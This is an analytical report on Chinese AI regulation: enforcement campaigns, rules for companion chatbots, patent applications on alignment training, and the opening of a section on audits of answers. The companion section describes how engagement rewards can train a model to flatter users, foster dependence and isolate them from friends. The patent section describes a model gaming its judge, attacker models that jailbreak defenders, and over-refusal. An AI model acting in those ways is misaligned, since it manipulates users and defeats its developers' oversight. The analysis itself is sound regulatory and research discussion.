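Local penalties mostly concern unsafe content and missing filings or registrations, according to Mondaq. The CAC's national campaigns have targeted both. The first phase of the 2025 campaign, which began in April, covered unfiled models, training data, content safety and labelling. The second covered uses of AI such as spreading rumours, making pornography and impersonating people. In April 2026 the CAC began another campaign, which would also check whether large models met the registration rules, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

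The table gives the results the CAC announced. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Yicai and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

| Campaign phase | AI products, websites or apps | Items of content removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2025 | more than 3,500 | more than 960,000 | nearly 3,700 |
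| First phase, 2026 | more than 14,000 | more than 6 million | more than 26,000 |
| Second phase, 2026 | more than 2,400 | more than 5.61 million | more than 49,000 |

The first phase in 2026 produced about four times as many cases against products as the first phase in 2025, and about six times as many removals. This could reflect stricter enforcement, more AI content online or a broader way of counting.

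By June 2025, platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 posts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents, and more than 1,400 accounts had received penalties, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The number of posts removed is about 85% of the CAC's 2025 nationwide total for removed content. The city's regulator supervises large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, which may explain part of the high share, but the two counts may not be comparable.

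These totals are weak evidence about how chatbots behave, because much of the content came from people who used AI to impersonate celebrities or invent disasters and then posted the results. In February 2026, for example, the authorities announced penalties against 13,421 accounts in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, as TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports.

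The published cases against named services are more informative. In the Chongqing case of July 2024, two websites had to stop because of missing paperwork, and Mondaq mentions no complaint about their answers. According to etnet, the CAC announced action on 28 April 2026 against three ByteDance products for failing to label AI content properly: the video editor Jianying, the voice-chat app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. Regulators summoned and warned the operators, ordered corrections and disciplined the people responsible.

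In the second phase of the 2026 campaign, the CAC named platforms whose AI characters had written sexual dialogue. Those that deliberately failed to correct the problem faced warnings, administrative penalties or removal of their apps, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc mạnh tay dọn rác mạng*. Shanghai's regulator had ordered a companion app to make similar corrections in June 2025.

Regulators therefore punish both missing paperwork and bad output, and a missing filing can stop a service even if nobody has complained about its answers. The providers of sexual dialogue seem to have had a chance to correct it first, though the cases are too few to show a consistent policy. None of the cases involved a general chatbot's answer about politics, a model that fell below the 90% threshold, or a model that refused too many questions. Officials may handle such failures privately, as they did with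 the company in Hangzhou before its model was approved.

The 2026 campaign seems to have changed filters more than models. According to Yicai's list of improvements from the CAC's July statement, Alibaba refined its keyword blocking, Zhipu built a model to check conversations in which the user's intention changes partway through, and MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses. The exception was DeepSeek's improvement, which looks for malicious samples in training data. By September, the companies behind Doubao, Qwen and two other chatbots had tightened their review of both training content and output, according to Xinhua. Companies can add filters quickly and show them to inspectors, which suits a campaign that lasts a few months. The filing test gives them more reason to change the model itself.

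## Companion and emotional chat services

The 2026 campaign named platforms whose AI characters wrote sexual dialogue, but characters can also harm users without writing anything obscene. A companion service gives a chatbot a lasting personality, such as a girlfriend or a mentor, and the chatbot remembers the user from day to day. *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, a legal guide on Mondaq, lists ByteDance's Maoxiang and MiniMax's Xingye among the better-known examples. According to the guide, one mark of such a product is that the company uses the user's bond with the character to lengthen sessions or increase spending.

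Since 15 July 2026 these services have had their own regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* ("the companion rules"). The CAC and four other bodies issued it on 10 April.

### Conversation length as a reward

Suppose a developer gives a companion model one point for every reply the user stays to read. If the user leaves with probability $q$ after each reply, the average number of replies is $1/q$.

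For example, one version of the model might help the user with the noisy neighbour write to the building manager. This largely solves her problem, so she has a 25% chance of leaving after each reply and reads four replies on average. Another version might tell her how patient she is and how badly everyone treats her. She then has a 10% chance of leaving after each reply and reads ten on average. Training makes flattering replies more likely, even though nobody at the company asked for them.

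Dependence can develop in the same way if the reward also counts return visits. A user who sees friends three evenings a week might talk to the chatbot on the other four. If its replies gradually lead her to see friends only once a week, she talks to it on six evenings instead of four, and the reward rises by 50%. This can happen without any plan to isolate her, because training reinforces whatever replies were followed by more conversation.

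*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The paper's definition covers interfaces, but rewarding a model for longer conversations can teach it the same tactics.

Replacing message counts with preference data only partly solves the problem. Annotators can recognise crude manipulation, but people often like being told they are right, and a reward model can learn this preference.

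### From the draft to the rules in force

Officials could already act against companion apps for obscene content. In June 2025, Shanghai's regulator ordered the app Zhumengdao to correct its characters' dialogue. The existing content rules were less useful against a character that politely persuades a lonely user to drop her friends.

The CAC's draft of 27 December 2025 addressed this directly, but it was only a proposal, and the five bodies changed much of it.

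| | Draft, December 2025 | In force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | humanlike services with emotional interaction | the emotional interaction must be continuous |
| Training data | must conform to core socialist values and reflect fine traditional Chinese culture | must have lawful sources and conform to the law and core socialist values |
| Training on users' conversations | separate consent for all of them | separate consent for those that are sensitive personal information |
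| User in danger | a person takes over the conversation if the user announces suicide or self-harm | provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Two hours of continuous use | pop-up advising a pause | reminder about time spent, every two hours, in a pop-up or in the conversation |
| Minors | companionship with a guardian's consent | no virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other humanlike services under age 14 |
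| Older users | no imitation of their relatives | guidance and risk warnings, with no such ban |
| Users that trigger an assessment | 1 million registered or 100,000 active monthly | the same |
| New fines | none | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

In January, 贾 and 龙 (2026), two lawyers at Han Kun, wrote that the draft's term "emotional interaction" needed clarifying. The final text exempts customer service, question answering, office assistants, education and research, provided they involve no continuous emotional interaction. According to the Mondaq guide, a product called a "work assistant" could still fall under the rules if it remembers an employee's moods and maintains a relationship across conversations.

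The final text also prohibits catering to users excessively and inducing dependence or addiction in ways that damage their real relationships. The draft had banned services that damage relationships but did not mention excessive catering. Because the final clause also refers to damage, a single flattering reply probably does not violate it. A company would be at greater risk if such replies cut a user off from her family.

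The final rules are stricter than the draft about output that concerns core socialist values. They expressly ban content that goes against those values, as well as "historical nihilism", the official term for rejecting the Communist Party's account of history. A companion playing a Qing dynasty official therefore needs the same political training as a general chatbot and must also stay in character.

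The narrower consent rule may make less difference than it seems to. People tell companions about illness, money and sex, so a developer would have to find and remove many sensitive messages or ask for consent to use everything. The law firm Han Kun (2026) warns in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the industry's usual opt-out may have to change. 张力, a law professor interviewed by Legal Daily in July 2026, argues that companies should ask for this permission separately and prominently, not include it in general terms.

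Any provider that launches a humanlike service, or adds such a function, must assess it and send the report to the provincial regulator, even if its user numbers fall below the thresholds. The Mondaq guide treats this assessment as separate from those for model and algorithm filing.

The fines are small. The maximum fine for harm to someone's life or health is 200,000 yuan, or about US$30,000 at the exchange rate implied by Zhipu's results. MiniMax's consumer products earned that much about every three hours in the first half of 2026. Suspension of the service is a more serious threat.

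### One message, two answers

Late one evening, a user tells her AI companion that the dog next door has kept her awake all week. She says that only the companion understands her, and that she has cancelled tomorrow's dinner with a friend so she can talk to it longer. Now she has to sleep. The model produces two candidate answers, shown here with invented figures.

| | First answer | Second answer |
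|---|---|---|
| Text | I'm so happy you chose me. Your friend never listens the way I do. Stay ten more minutes? | What an exhausting week. I enjoy our talks, but dinner might do you good. Tomorrow we can write to the building manager. Sleep well. |
| Further messages that night | 12 | 0 |
| Reward at 0.1 points per message | 1.2 | 0 |

A reward for length favours the first answer, but under the companion rules an annotator should choose the second. The first flatters the user, disparages her friend and tries to keep her talking, even though providers must not continue the interaction to obstruct a user who asks to leave.

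The rules don't mention annotators or reward models, so a company has to write its own labelling instructions. Sensible instructions would have annotators mark down replies that make a user feel guilty for leaving, use affection to sell something, or claim to come from a human. A reply that calms the user and encourages her to seek help should score higher than one that agrees with a self-destructive plan.

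Annotators shouldn't mark replies down for warmth itself, since Han Kun reads the rules as aimed at manipulation, not at emotional expression or a humanlike personality. As with refusals, the training pairs must keep the reward model from scoring replies by tone alone. They should include some pairs in which a kind reply beats a cold one, and some in which both replies are kind but only one is manipulative.

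Dependence is hard to judge from a single reply because it may develop over weeks. An annotator who sees only one evening's conversation doesn't know whether the user has cancelled dinner plans once or many times. Showing annotators the whole chat history would help, but it would also expose far more of the user's private life.

### Signals that no longer work as plain rewards

The companion rules forbid providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A reward function is an explicit statement of a company's goal, so a developer that trains directly on session length, return visits or spending would struggle to convince an assessor that it isn't trying to induce dependence.

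Subtracting a penalty may not be enough. Suppose the developer keeps the 0.1 points per message and deducts 2 points whenever a reply discourages the user from seeing friends. Such a reply still raises the total score if it produces more than 20 extra messages. It would be safer to stop rewarding length, or to cap that reward well below the penalty. The developer could also ask users the next day whether the conversation had helped, though a user who is attached to the chatbot might say yes even if it hadn't.

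The company's assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service, and the company must warn users who show signs of dependence. It may now have to explain a rise in session length that once looked like success.

The rules mention negative sampling and adversarial training as ways to make output safer. For a companion service, negative sampling would mean showing the model examples of manipulative replies to avoid, and adversarial training would mean training it on conversations designed to provoke such replies. The rules don't specify how to do either.

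### What belongs outside the model

A language model has no reliable clock, so ordinary software should count the two hours. The software can then show a pop-up reminder or instruct the model to mention the time in its next reply. California's law on companion chatbots requires a reminder every three hours, and only for minors, according to the Mondaq guide, while the Chinese rule covers all users.

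The exit button, the age check, the minors' mode and the option to copy or delete past conversations also belong in the interface. Training the model is a useful second safeguard for minors. A 15-year-old may ask an ordinary character to act as her boyfriend even if no menu offers that role, and the model should decline.

Detecting danger requires both software and people. Suppose a service has 100,000 users a day, of whom 20 are at serious risk. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would identify 18 people in danger and raise about 100 false alarms. It would be cruel to call a mother about her son's suicide plan when he was only writing a detective story, so a company has good reason to have staff check first. The draft rules would have required a person to take over once a user announced a suicide plan, but the final rules let the company decide how to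 organise this.

### How companies responded

The largest companies withdrew features before the rules took effect. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* on 5 July that Doubao and Qwen would disable custom humanlike agents. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* gives 10 July as the shutdown date for Qwen's humanlike agents and 15 July for its other agent features and Doubao's personas. Tencent had made the same change to Yuanbao in June.

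Users had built these characters with a few lines of instructions. According to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, the most popular included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols. A company cannot test every character that Doubao's more than 300 million monthly users might invent, as it could test a fixed cast before launch.

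Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, presumably Maoxiang. ByteDance thus moved emotional chat out of its general assistant, which makes it easier to argue that the assistant is exempt. According to the Mondaq guide, several companies moved their agents to dedicated apps to handle compliance in one place.

Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that Doubao attributed the closure to "product adjustment". An industry commentator told them that limited commercial prospects may also have contributed. Regulation is more likely to be the main cause, given the date and the simultaneous notices, but a profitable feature might have survived in a modified form.

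MiniMax couldn't follow ByteDance's example so easily, because its Xingye app is already dedicated to companionship. Reports on the closures in The Straits Times and The Decoder name ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but not MiniMax. For a company in its position, the practical options are to change the characters, retrain the model or build the required controls around it.

Closing a feature can also hurt the people the rules are meant to protect. AFP's *Like my lover Chinese users bid farewell to AI companions* describes users' painful farewells. Doubao let users view and export their conversations until 15 October, after which it would delete them permanently. The companion rules require providers to give advance notice of a closure where possible, but not to help users who are attached to a character.

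### The case for the rules and the objections

A CAC official, quoted in United Daily News' *中國發布AI擬人化管理辦法* (2026), justified the rules by citing growing risks to minors, users' lives and health, and information security. Another reason, according to Han Kun's lawyers, is that a companion that is always patient and positive may change what people expect of one another and weaken their social skills. 陈亮, a law dean quoted in Economic Information Daily in July 2026, expects the rules to push companies away from maximizing immersion and user retention and towards healthier products.

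The Straits Times reports that some companies warned rigid rules would hinder innovation. Singer and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft could impose significant compliance burdens. The narrower scope and consent rule removed some of those burdens, but the ban on virtual partners for minors and the fines added others.

It is harder to tell whether the rules reduce dependence. The assessments will contain relevant data, but companies must send them to provincial regulators and need not publish them. There is also no numerical test for "excessive" catering comparable to the national standard's qualified rate. 范科峰 of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, quoted in the same Economic Information Daily article, wants supporting standards, which might eventually include such a test.

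董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the rules for identifying vulnerable users by age alone and propose also considering mental state. A depressed 30-year-old may well need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old. But to protect such users, a provider would have to infer from private conversations who is depressed, which would create the kind of sensitive information the rules try to protect.

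## What Chinese patents show about practice

Patent applications are public, unlike the safety assessments that companies send to regulators, and they often describe training methods in more detail than company announcements do.

### How to read an application

A company applies for a Chinese patent with the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA). CNIPA publishes the application, and an examiner later decides whether the invention is new and inventive enough for a patent. The publication number ends in A for a published application and B for a granted patent. Seven applications on training language models that CNIPA published in May 2026 all have numbers ending in A.

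Even a granted patent doesn't show that the company uses the method. Examiners don't check whether any product uses the invention, and companies also file patents to block rivals or to have something to bargain with. A company can also train its models in a certain way for years without patenting anything. OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, according to *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on secrecy and speed.

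A patent's claims are a numbered list defining what the applicant wants to own, and its description explains the invention and gives examples. Applicants usually write claims broadly, so a claim can cover a version that nobody has built. *Large language model value alignment method, device, equipment and storage medium* (Tan, Yang and Zhu, 2026), from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, where the three work, claims two ways of extracting human preferences from data. Their paper on the method describes both but uses only one in its main experiments.

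Applications normally appear about 18 months after filing. The seven published in May 2026 took only 88 to 132 days, presumably because the applicants asked for early publication, which Chinese law allows. If a competitor filed on 21 January 2026 and didn't request this, its application might not appear until July 2027.

English copies of Chinese patents are often machine translations, and some of the errors are serious. The translation of *Reinforcement learning method, apparatus, device, storage medium, and computer program product* (Sun, Si and colleagues, 2026), an application by the security company Qihoo 360, refers to a "triangle color model". The Chinese was almost certainly 三角色, "three roles", which the software wrongly split into 三角, "triangle", and 色, "colour".

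### How many applications there are

WIPO counts patent families, each of which groups all the filings for one invention. Inventors in China published more than 43,000 families on generative AI in 2024 and 2025, about three quarters of the world total and more than in the previous ten years combined. Chinese applicants mostly file only at home. Worldwide, about 9% of the families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions. Companies usually pay for foreign filings when they expect an invention to be valuable, so a domestic-only application is weaker evidence of commercial importance.

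By the end of 2025, Tencent had published 2,702 patent families, Baidu 1,902, Alibaba 805, ByteDance 789, and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, 353. These totals cover all of generative AI, including image generators and voice software, so they don't show which company does the most alignment work. The State Grid Corporation, an electricity company, has more families than Alibaba. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are not among WIPO's top 25 owners, although DeepSeek's and Zhipu's papers are among the best public evidence on Chinese training methods.

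### Inventions that harm the public interest

Article 5 of the Patent Law bars patents on inventions that violate the law or social morality or harm the public interest, as Mondaq's *Patent rules changed for AI and bistream* explains. Since 1 January 2026, CNIPA's revised examination guidelines have applied this article to AI in more detail. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026*, a legal guide, data collection, labelling, rule-setting and recommendation algorithms must not contain content that is illegal, unethical or against the public interest. China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) says CNIPA added examples of refusals on these grounds.

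Under Article 5, the only consequence is that CNIPA refuses the patent, although Chambers calls this a prohibition. A company that never applies is unaffected, and one whose application is refused can still use its method unless another law forbids it. CNIPA nevertheless wants examination to guide AI towards the public interest, according to a sponsored article in Managing IP, *Analysing China’s stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications*.

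Because the guidelines mention labelling and rules, an examiner could object to an alignment method itself. An application for a method that rewards a companion chatbot for keeping lonely users online would be an obvious candidate for refusal. Applicants therefore have a reason to leave out doubtful data and goals, so their absence from a company's applications is weak evidence that the company avoids them. Chambers adds that the revision requires applicants to disclose model architecture, which may make later applications more informative.

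### Qihoo's attacker, defender and evaluator

Qihoo's application describes three language models that train in turn. The attacker writes difficult requests for the other two to train on. The defender is the dialogue model the developer wants to make safer, and the evaluator judges its replies. Qihoo says it aims to align a model without large amounts of manual labelling.

The claims mention a three-level reward but give no numbers. The numbers are in Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, a paper that appeared in January 2026, the month Qihoo filed. Three of the application's four inventors are among its authors, and the three models, the reward levels and the voting all match, so it almost certainly describes the same system. For the question about a poison that leaves no trace, the rewards would be:

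| Defender's reply | Class | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names a poison | negative | −1 |
| Apologises and declines | rejective | 0 |
| Declines and suggests the building manager | positive | +1 |

Like the reward that Alibaba built around Qwen3Guard, this one pays more for useful help than for a bare apology, but the model takes a risk when it tries to help. Suppose an attempt at a helpful answer turns out harmful with probability $p$, and the penalty for harm is $k$ points. The attempt beats a plain refusal if

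$$(1-p) - kp > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{1}{1+k}$$

With Qihoo's penalty of one point, the model scores better on average by answering than by refusing, even if the answer has a 49% chance of being harmful. To make the model refuse unless the risk was below 10%, a developer would need a penalty of nine points, and for a risk below 5% it would need 19. Training also makes the model's answers safer, so the share that are harmful should fall well below 49%. But a company worried about its qualified rate would have good reason to set a heavier penalty than the paper's.

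The evaluator is also trained, using examples that come from other models. Several safety models first judge whether a reply is safe, and other models then judge whether it is useful. The majority decides the label. If three models were each right 85% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But models often make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct. Tan, Yu and colleagues use models from different families to reduce these shared mistakes, and they acknowledge that the remaining errors could grow over repeated rounds.

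The team started from Qwen3 models of three sizes. After ten rounds, attacks on the largest, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded 4.4% of the time on the safety test AIR-Bench 2024, down from 13.9%, and 4.6% of the time on JailBreakBench, down from 31.5%. The model's coding score rose from 55.9 to 56.2, and its score for following instructions fell from 86.7 to 85.7. The team suspects that the reward for useful answers protected these general abilities. But a model can also lower the success rate of attacks by refusing more often, and the coding and instruction tests would not detect whether it had begun to refuse harmless questions about dogs and poison.

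The evaluator's results are less convincing. Training raised the largest version's accuracy on the test replies only from 97.0% to 98.2%. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 54.9% to 64.3% and the smallest from 48.2% to 56.2%, so both still misclassified more than a third of the replies. The test was probably easier than real use, since the team kept only replies on which two automatic labelling methods agreed. A small company that copied the method with a small evaluator would be training on very noisy rewards.

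A company could use the system fairly directly for a Chinese filing. The evaluator is instructed to assess replies against a written policy, which the company could base on the national standard's 31 risks. The instructions also define the worst class as "risky or sensitive". In China, "sensitive" often refers to politics, but it has other uses, so the word is only a slight hint that Qihoo had political content in mind.

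An assessor could object to this way of saving labour, because the evaluator learns from stored, labelled replies. These look much like safety annotation data, which would need human approval.

### Moving probability between words

The Shenzhen Institutes, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, filed a patent application for a method that adds a term to existing training methods such as DPO. All three inventors also co-wrote the matching paper, *PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in April, after the filing.

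The term uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that calculates the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, much as a builder might plan how to move heaps of sand. Here the sand is probability. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the method measures how far those probabilities are from a target based on people's preferences. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{base}} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \big|F_Q(x_i)-F_P(x_i)\big|\,(x_{i+1}-x_i)$$

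$L_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the loss of the existing method, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term. The team set $\alpha$ to 8. $x_i$ is the norm (length) of a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token in the model. The method sorts the tokens by this norm. $F_Q$ and $F_P$ are the running totals, in that order, of the model's probabilities and the target's, respectively.

The method builds the target by counting how often each token appears in preferred and rejected answers. For each token, $d_i$ is its share of all preferred text minus its share of all rejected text. Probabilities can't be negative, so the method subtracts the lowest difference from every $d_i$, then scales the results to add up to one.

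The following example has a vocabulary of only three tokens and uses invented figures.

| Token | Share of preferred text | Share of rejected text | $d_i$ | Target | Model | Embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poison | 10% | 60% | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| sorry | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.333 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| manager | 60% | 10% | +0.5 | 0.667 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

After "poison", the running totals are 0.5 for the model and 0 for the target, and the distance to the next token is 0.2. After "sorry", they are 0.8 and 0.333, and the distance is 0.8. The transport cost is therefore

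$$0.5\times0.2 + 0.467\times0.8 = 0.473$$

With $\alpha$ at 8, this adds about 3.8 to the loss. If the term leads training to shift probability from "poison" to "manager", so that the model's probabilities become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the unweighted penalty falls to 0.173 and the amount added to the loss falls to about 1.4.

Zhu and colleagues say that embeddings let the method account for what tokens mean. But the formula uses only the length of each embedding, not its direction. A vector and its opposite have the same length, so moving probability between two tokens with opposite embeddings would carry no penalty.

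The target also weakens as the vocabulary grows. The differences $d_i$ always add up to zero, because both sets of shares add up to one. The target for a token is therefore

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{d_i}{|d_{\min}|}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d_{\min}$ the lowest difference. In a vocabulary of 100,000, a token that never appears in the data gets a target of 0.001%. One that people preferred as strongly as they rejected "poison" gets 0.002%. The target is almost flat, while a language model normally concentrates its probability on a few likely words. If the team implemented the formula as written, much of the penalty would come from this ordinary concentration and rather little from human preferences.

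The method still improved the reported safety scores. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one automated attack succeeded 25.8% of the time after DPO and 16.9% after DPO with the new term. For a fine-tuned Qwen model under another attack, the rate fell only from 53.4% to 49.2%. The improvement may be real even if the explanation for it is wrong, since almost any extra penalty can change how far a model drifts in training. A comparison with a completely flat target would help settle whether the explanation is right.

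The application has "value alignment" in its title, but the values in its safety experiment were not specifically Chinese. The team trained on 4,000 examples from an improved version of Anthropic's English preference data, to which earlier researchers had added ChatGPT answers.

### Alipay's three ways of scoring answers

Ant Group's payment company, Alipay, filed three of the seven applications. Each changes how a model earns its reward.

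Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Model training method and device based on updating reward rule set*, address the problem of a model that learns to exploit its judge. One language model answers questions, and a second scores each step of its reasoning against written rules. The system then collects suspicious cases. A score may be unusually high or low, the judge may have been unsure of it, or the steps of one answer may have received very different scores. Another model can also flag answers that seem to exploit a loophole. A further model reads these cases and proposes adding, changing or deleting rules. (The English translation calls the judge "the second largest language model" in places, where the original evidently means "the second large language model".)

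Suppose one rule gives a point for every practical step in an answer about the barking dog. The dialogue model starts to earn 30 points by listing trivial steps such as "stand up", "find a pen" and "remove the cap". That score exceeds the upper limit, so the system adds a rule that trivial steps earn nothing. Moonshot's team wrote rules against known tricks by hand, whereas Alipay's method would find new tricks during training and respond to them.

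No claim requires a person to approve a new rule. If a safety rule caused many low scores, the reviewing model might propose deleting it, and the dialogue model's reward would rise even if its answers did not improve. A company using this method for safety would need to lock some rules or have staff review the changes. Written rules do make compliance easier, because a company could add a rule for a newly prohibited subject without collecting new comparisons.

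The second application, *Method and device based on reinforcement learning training model* (Xu, 2026), deals with judges whose scores vary from one occasion to the next. It replaces absolute scores with comparisons. The model being trained and several finished models answer the same question, and a judge decides whether the new answer is better than each of the others on several criteria. With three finished models and four criteria, there are 12 verdicts, and an answer that wins nine of them gets a reward of 0.75.

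With this method, the judge has to make 48 comparisons if the model writes 16 answers to a question, whereas ordinary scoring needs only 16 scores. The comparisons also stop being useful once the model beats all its opponents every time, because every answer then earns the same reward. The criteria named in the claims are initiative, accuracy, usefulness and language quality. Safety isn't on the list, though the broadest claim would allow a company to add it. Other claims cover medical questions with images, which suggests one product Alipay may have in mind.

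The third application, *Reinforced learning method and device for large model* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2026), starts from questions with known answers. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The method multiplies this score by a confidence score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave the answer's tokens before reinforcement learning began. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a confidence score of 0.71. Limits keep the reward from getting too close to zero. The table shows the rewards for four answers to the earlier question about how long the dog barked, using limits of 0.3 and −0.3 and invented confidence scores.

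| Answer | Correctness | Confidence | Product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 minutes, in familiar wording | +1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 84 minutes, in unusual wording | +1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 72 minutes, in familiar wording | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 96 minutes, in unusual wording | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The method penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, which is sensible for a payment company whose users may act on the model's answers. But it also rewards a correct answer less if the old model gave it a low probability. GRPO with plain correctness rewards gives rare successes extra weight, so Alipay's version may train more smoothly but discover fewer new solutions. According to the abstract, the training data needs privacy protection, but the claims include no method for providing it.

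### Rewarding unusual ideas

Tezan, a Shanghai design-technology company, wants almost the opposite from its model. In *Big language model training method and device based on reinforcement learning*, Fan, Ding and Rao (2026) say that training on mathematics and code, where there is usually one right answer, makes a model less inventive. Their method uses PPO to reward each step in a chain of associations for moving far from the previous idea. A model that starts from "dog lead" would get a small reward for "collar" and a large one for "lighthouse". The reward is also higher if the model's suggestions at one step differ from one another.

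The patent's claims include no reward for relevance, so a random word could score very well. Designers would not pay for the result unless someone added such a reward. The method does not help with filing, and its purpose is clearly commercial.

### Learning from bank staff

The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) filed *Training method and device for large language model* (Tian, 2026) for a model that helps its customer-service staff. When a customer asks a question, the model suggests replies and search terms, and the employee decides what to send. Software records the question, the suggestions and the employee's final reply. The points where it records them appear in the translation as "buried points", a literal rendering of the Chinese term for code that logs what users do.

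Annotators then label the records on an online platform, and the bank retrains the model on them. ICBC says the usual practice of labelling offline and retraining periodically is slow and lets errors build up. After retraining, the system searches for new conversations that resemble the labelled ones and prompts staff to say whether the labels were accurate.

When an employee rejects a suggestion and writes something else, the bank gets a preferred reply and a rejected one as a by-product of normal work. If staff handle 10,000 questions a day and replace 30% of the suggestions, they produce 3,000 corrections, slightly more than the 2,800 comparisons the 20 annotators in the earlier budget would make in a day. The corrections come from people who know the bank's products, though annotators still have to label them.

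An accepted suggestion is weaker evidence than a corrected one. An employee with customers waiting may send a mediocre reply because it is good enough, and a model trained on such choices could learn to write replies that are merely acceptable.

None of the claims includes a step for asking for customers' consent or removing their personal details, although people discuss their accounts and debts with a bank. ICBC may still do both, since a patent applicant doesn't need to claim routine legal steps. The Interim Measures may not apply to the tool, because its users are employees, not the public, but China's privacy law would still apply to the conversations.

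### What the applications leave out

The seven applications are a tiny sample, given that patent offices worldwide published more than 100 generative-AI patent families a day in 2025. CNIPA published five of the seven on 12 May and two on 5 May, and the applicants filed all of them within about six weeks. None came from Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance or Alibaba itself. All seven date from after the national standard took effect, so they can't show whether companies changed their methods because of it.

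| Applicant and number | Filed | Published | Source of feedback | Problem claimed | Test results | Chinese rules named in abstract or claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qihoo, CN122021781A | 21 Jan 2026 | 12 May 2026 | evaluator trained on other models' votes | manual labelling, isolated training of each model, too little variety in attacks | in *TriPlay-RL* | none |
| Shenzhen Institutes, CN122021879A | 31 Dec 2025 | 12 May 2026 | preferred and rejected answers | training looks at tokens in isolation | in *PLOT* | none |
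| Alipay, CN122021928A | 13 Feb 2026 | 12 May 2026 | model judge with changing rules | unreliable or unsafe output | none in abstract or claims | none |
| Alipay, CN121981298A | 12 Jan 2026 | 5 May 2026 | comparison with other models' answers | inconsistent scores | none in abstract or claims | none |
| Alipay, CN122021968A | 21 Jan 2026 | 12 May 2026 | known answers, weighted by confidence | unstable training | none in abstract or claims | none |
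| ICBC, CN122021795A | 30 Jan 2026 | 12 May 2026 | staff choices and annotators | slow retraining, labelling errors | none in abstract or claims | none |
| Tezan, CN121981195A | 23 Jan 2026 | 5 May 2026 | distance between ideas | loss of creativity | none in abstract or claims | none |

Readers can check two of the applications against matching papers. *TriPlay-RL* reports how large the rewards were and how often the small evaluators failed, which Qihoo's claims omit. *PLOT* shows where the "values" in the experiments came from. The abstracts and claims of the other five applications contain no comparable evidence that their methods work.

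The rules may have influenced these applications despite what the last column shows. Chinese patents protect technical solutions, so applicants have good reason to present a legal or political problem as a technical one. Alipay does this openly in its application on changing rules, where it describes alignment as the correction of "technical defects". Still, most of the problems in the table would concern developers in any country. Qihoo's application fits the filing tests best, because its reward discourages both harmful answers and bare refusals, but a security company could also sell such a system to customers who make no filings.

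Zhang Xiangzheng, one of Qihoo's inventors, may also have helped to draft the national standard, but this is unconfirmed. A matching name on the list of drafters would not prove it, because different Chinese names can look the same in Latin letters. CNIPA's Order No. 84, which revised the examination guidelines, requires applicants to give identity information for every inventor, so the patent office should be able to tell two people apart, but the published application shows only the name. If it is the same person, Qihoo's methods may have informed the standard, or work on the standard may have informed Qihoo's research.

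## What audits find in the models' answers

Anyone can check how a finished chatbot behaves by asking it questions, whereas a patent application may describe a method that nobody uses. Several teams have asked Chinese models political questions and found that they treat Chinese politics differently from other subjects. The cause is harder to establish, so the table lists four possible causes and the results each would produce.

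| Possible cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Pre-training text | one-sided or wrong answers, more often in Chinese, from foreign models too |
| Later training, such as fine-tuning or RLHF | refusals or stock phrases from the downloaded weights, in several languages |
| A filter or hidden instructions in the service | error messages, withdrawn answers, different results when the same weights run elsewhere |
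| The researchers' choice of questions or models | a gap between Chinese and foreign models that changes when the choice changes |

### Hosted services and downloaded weights

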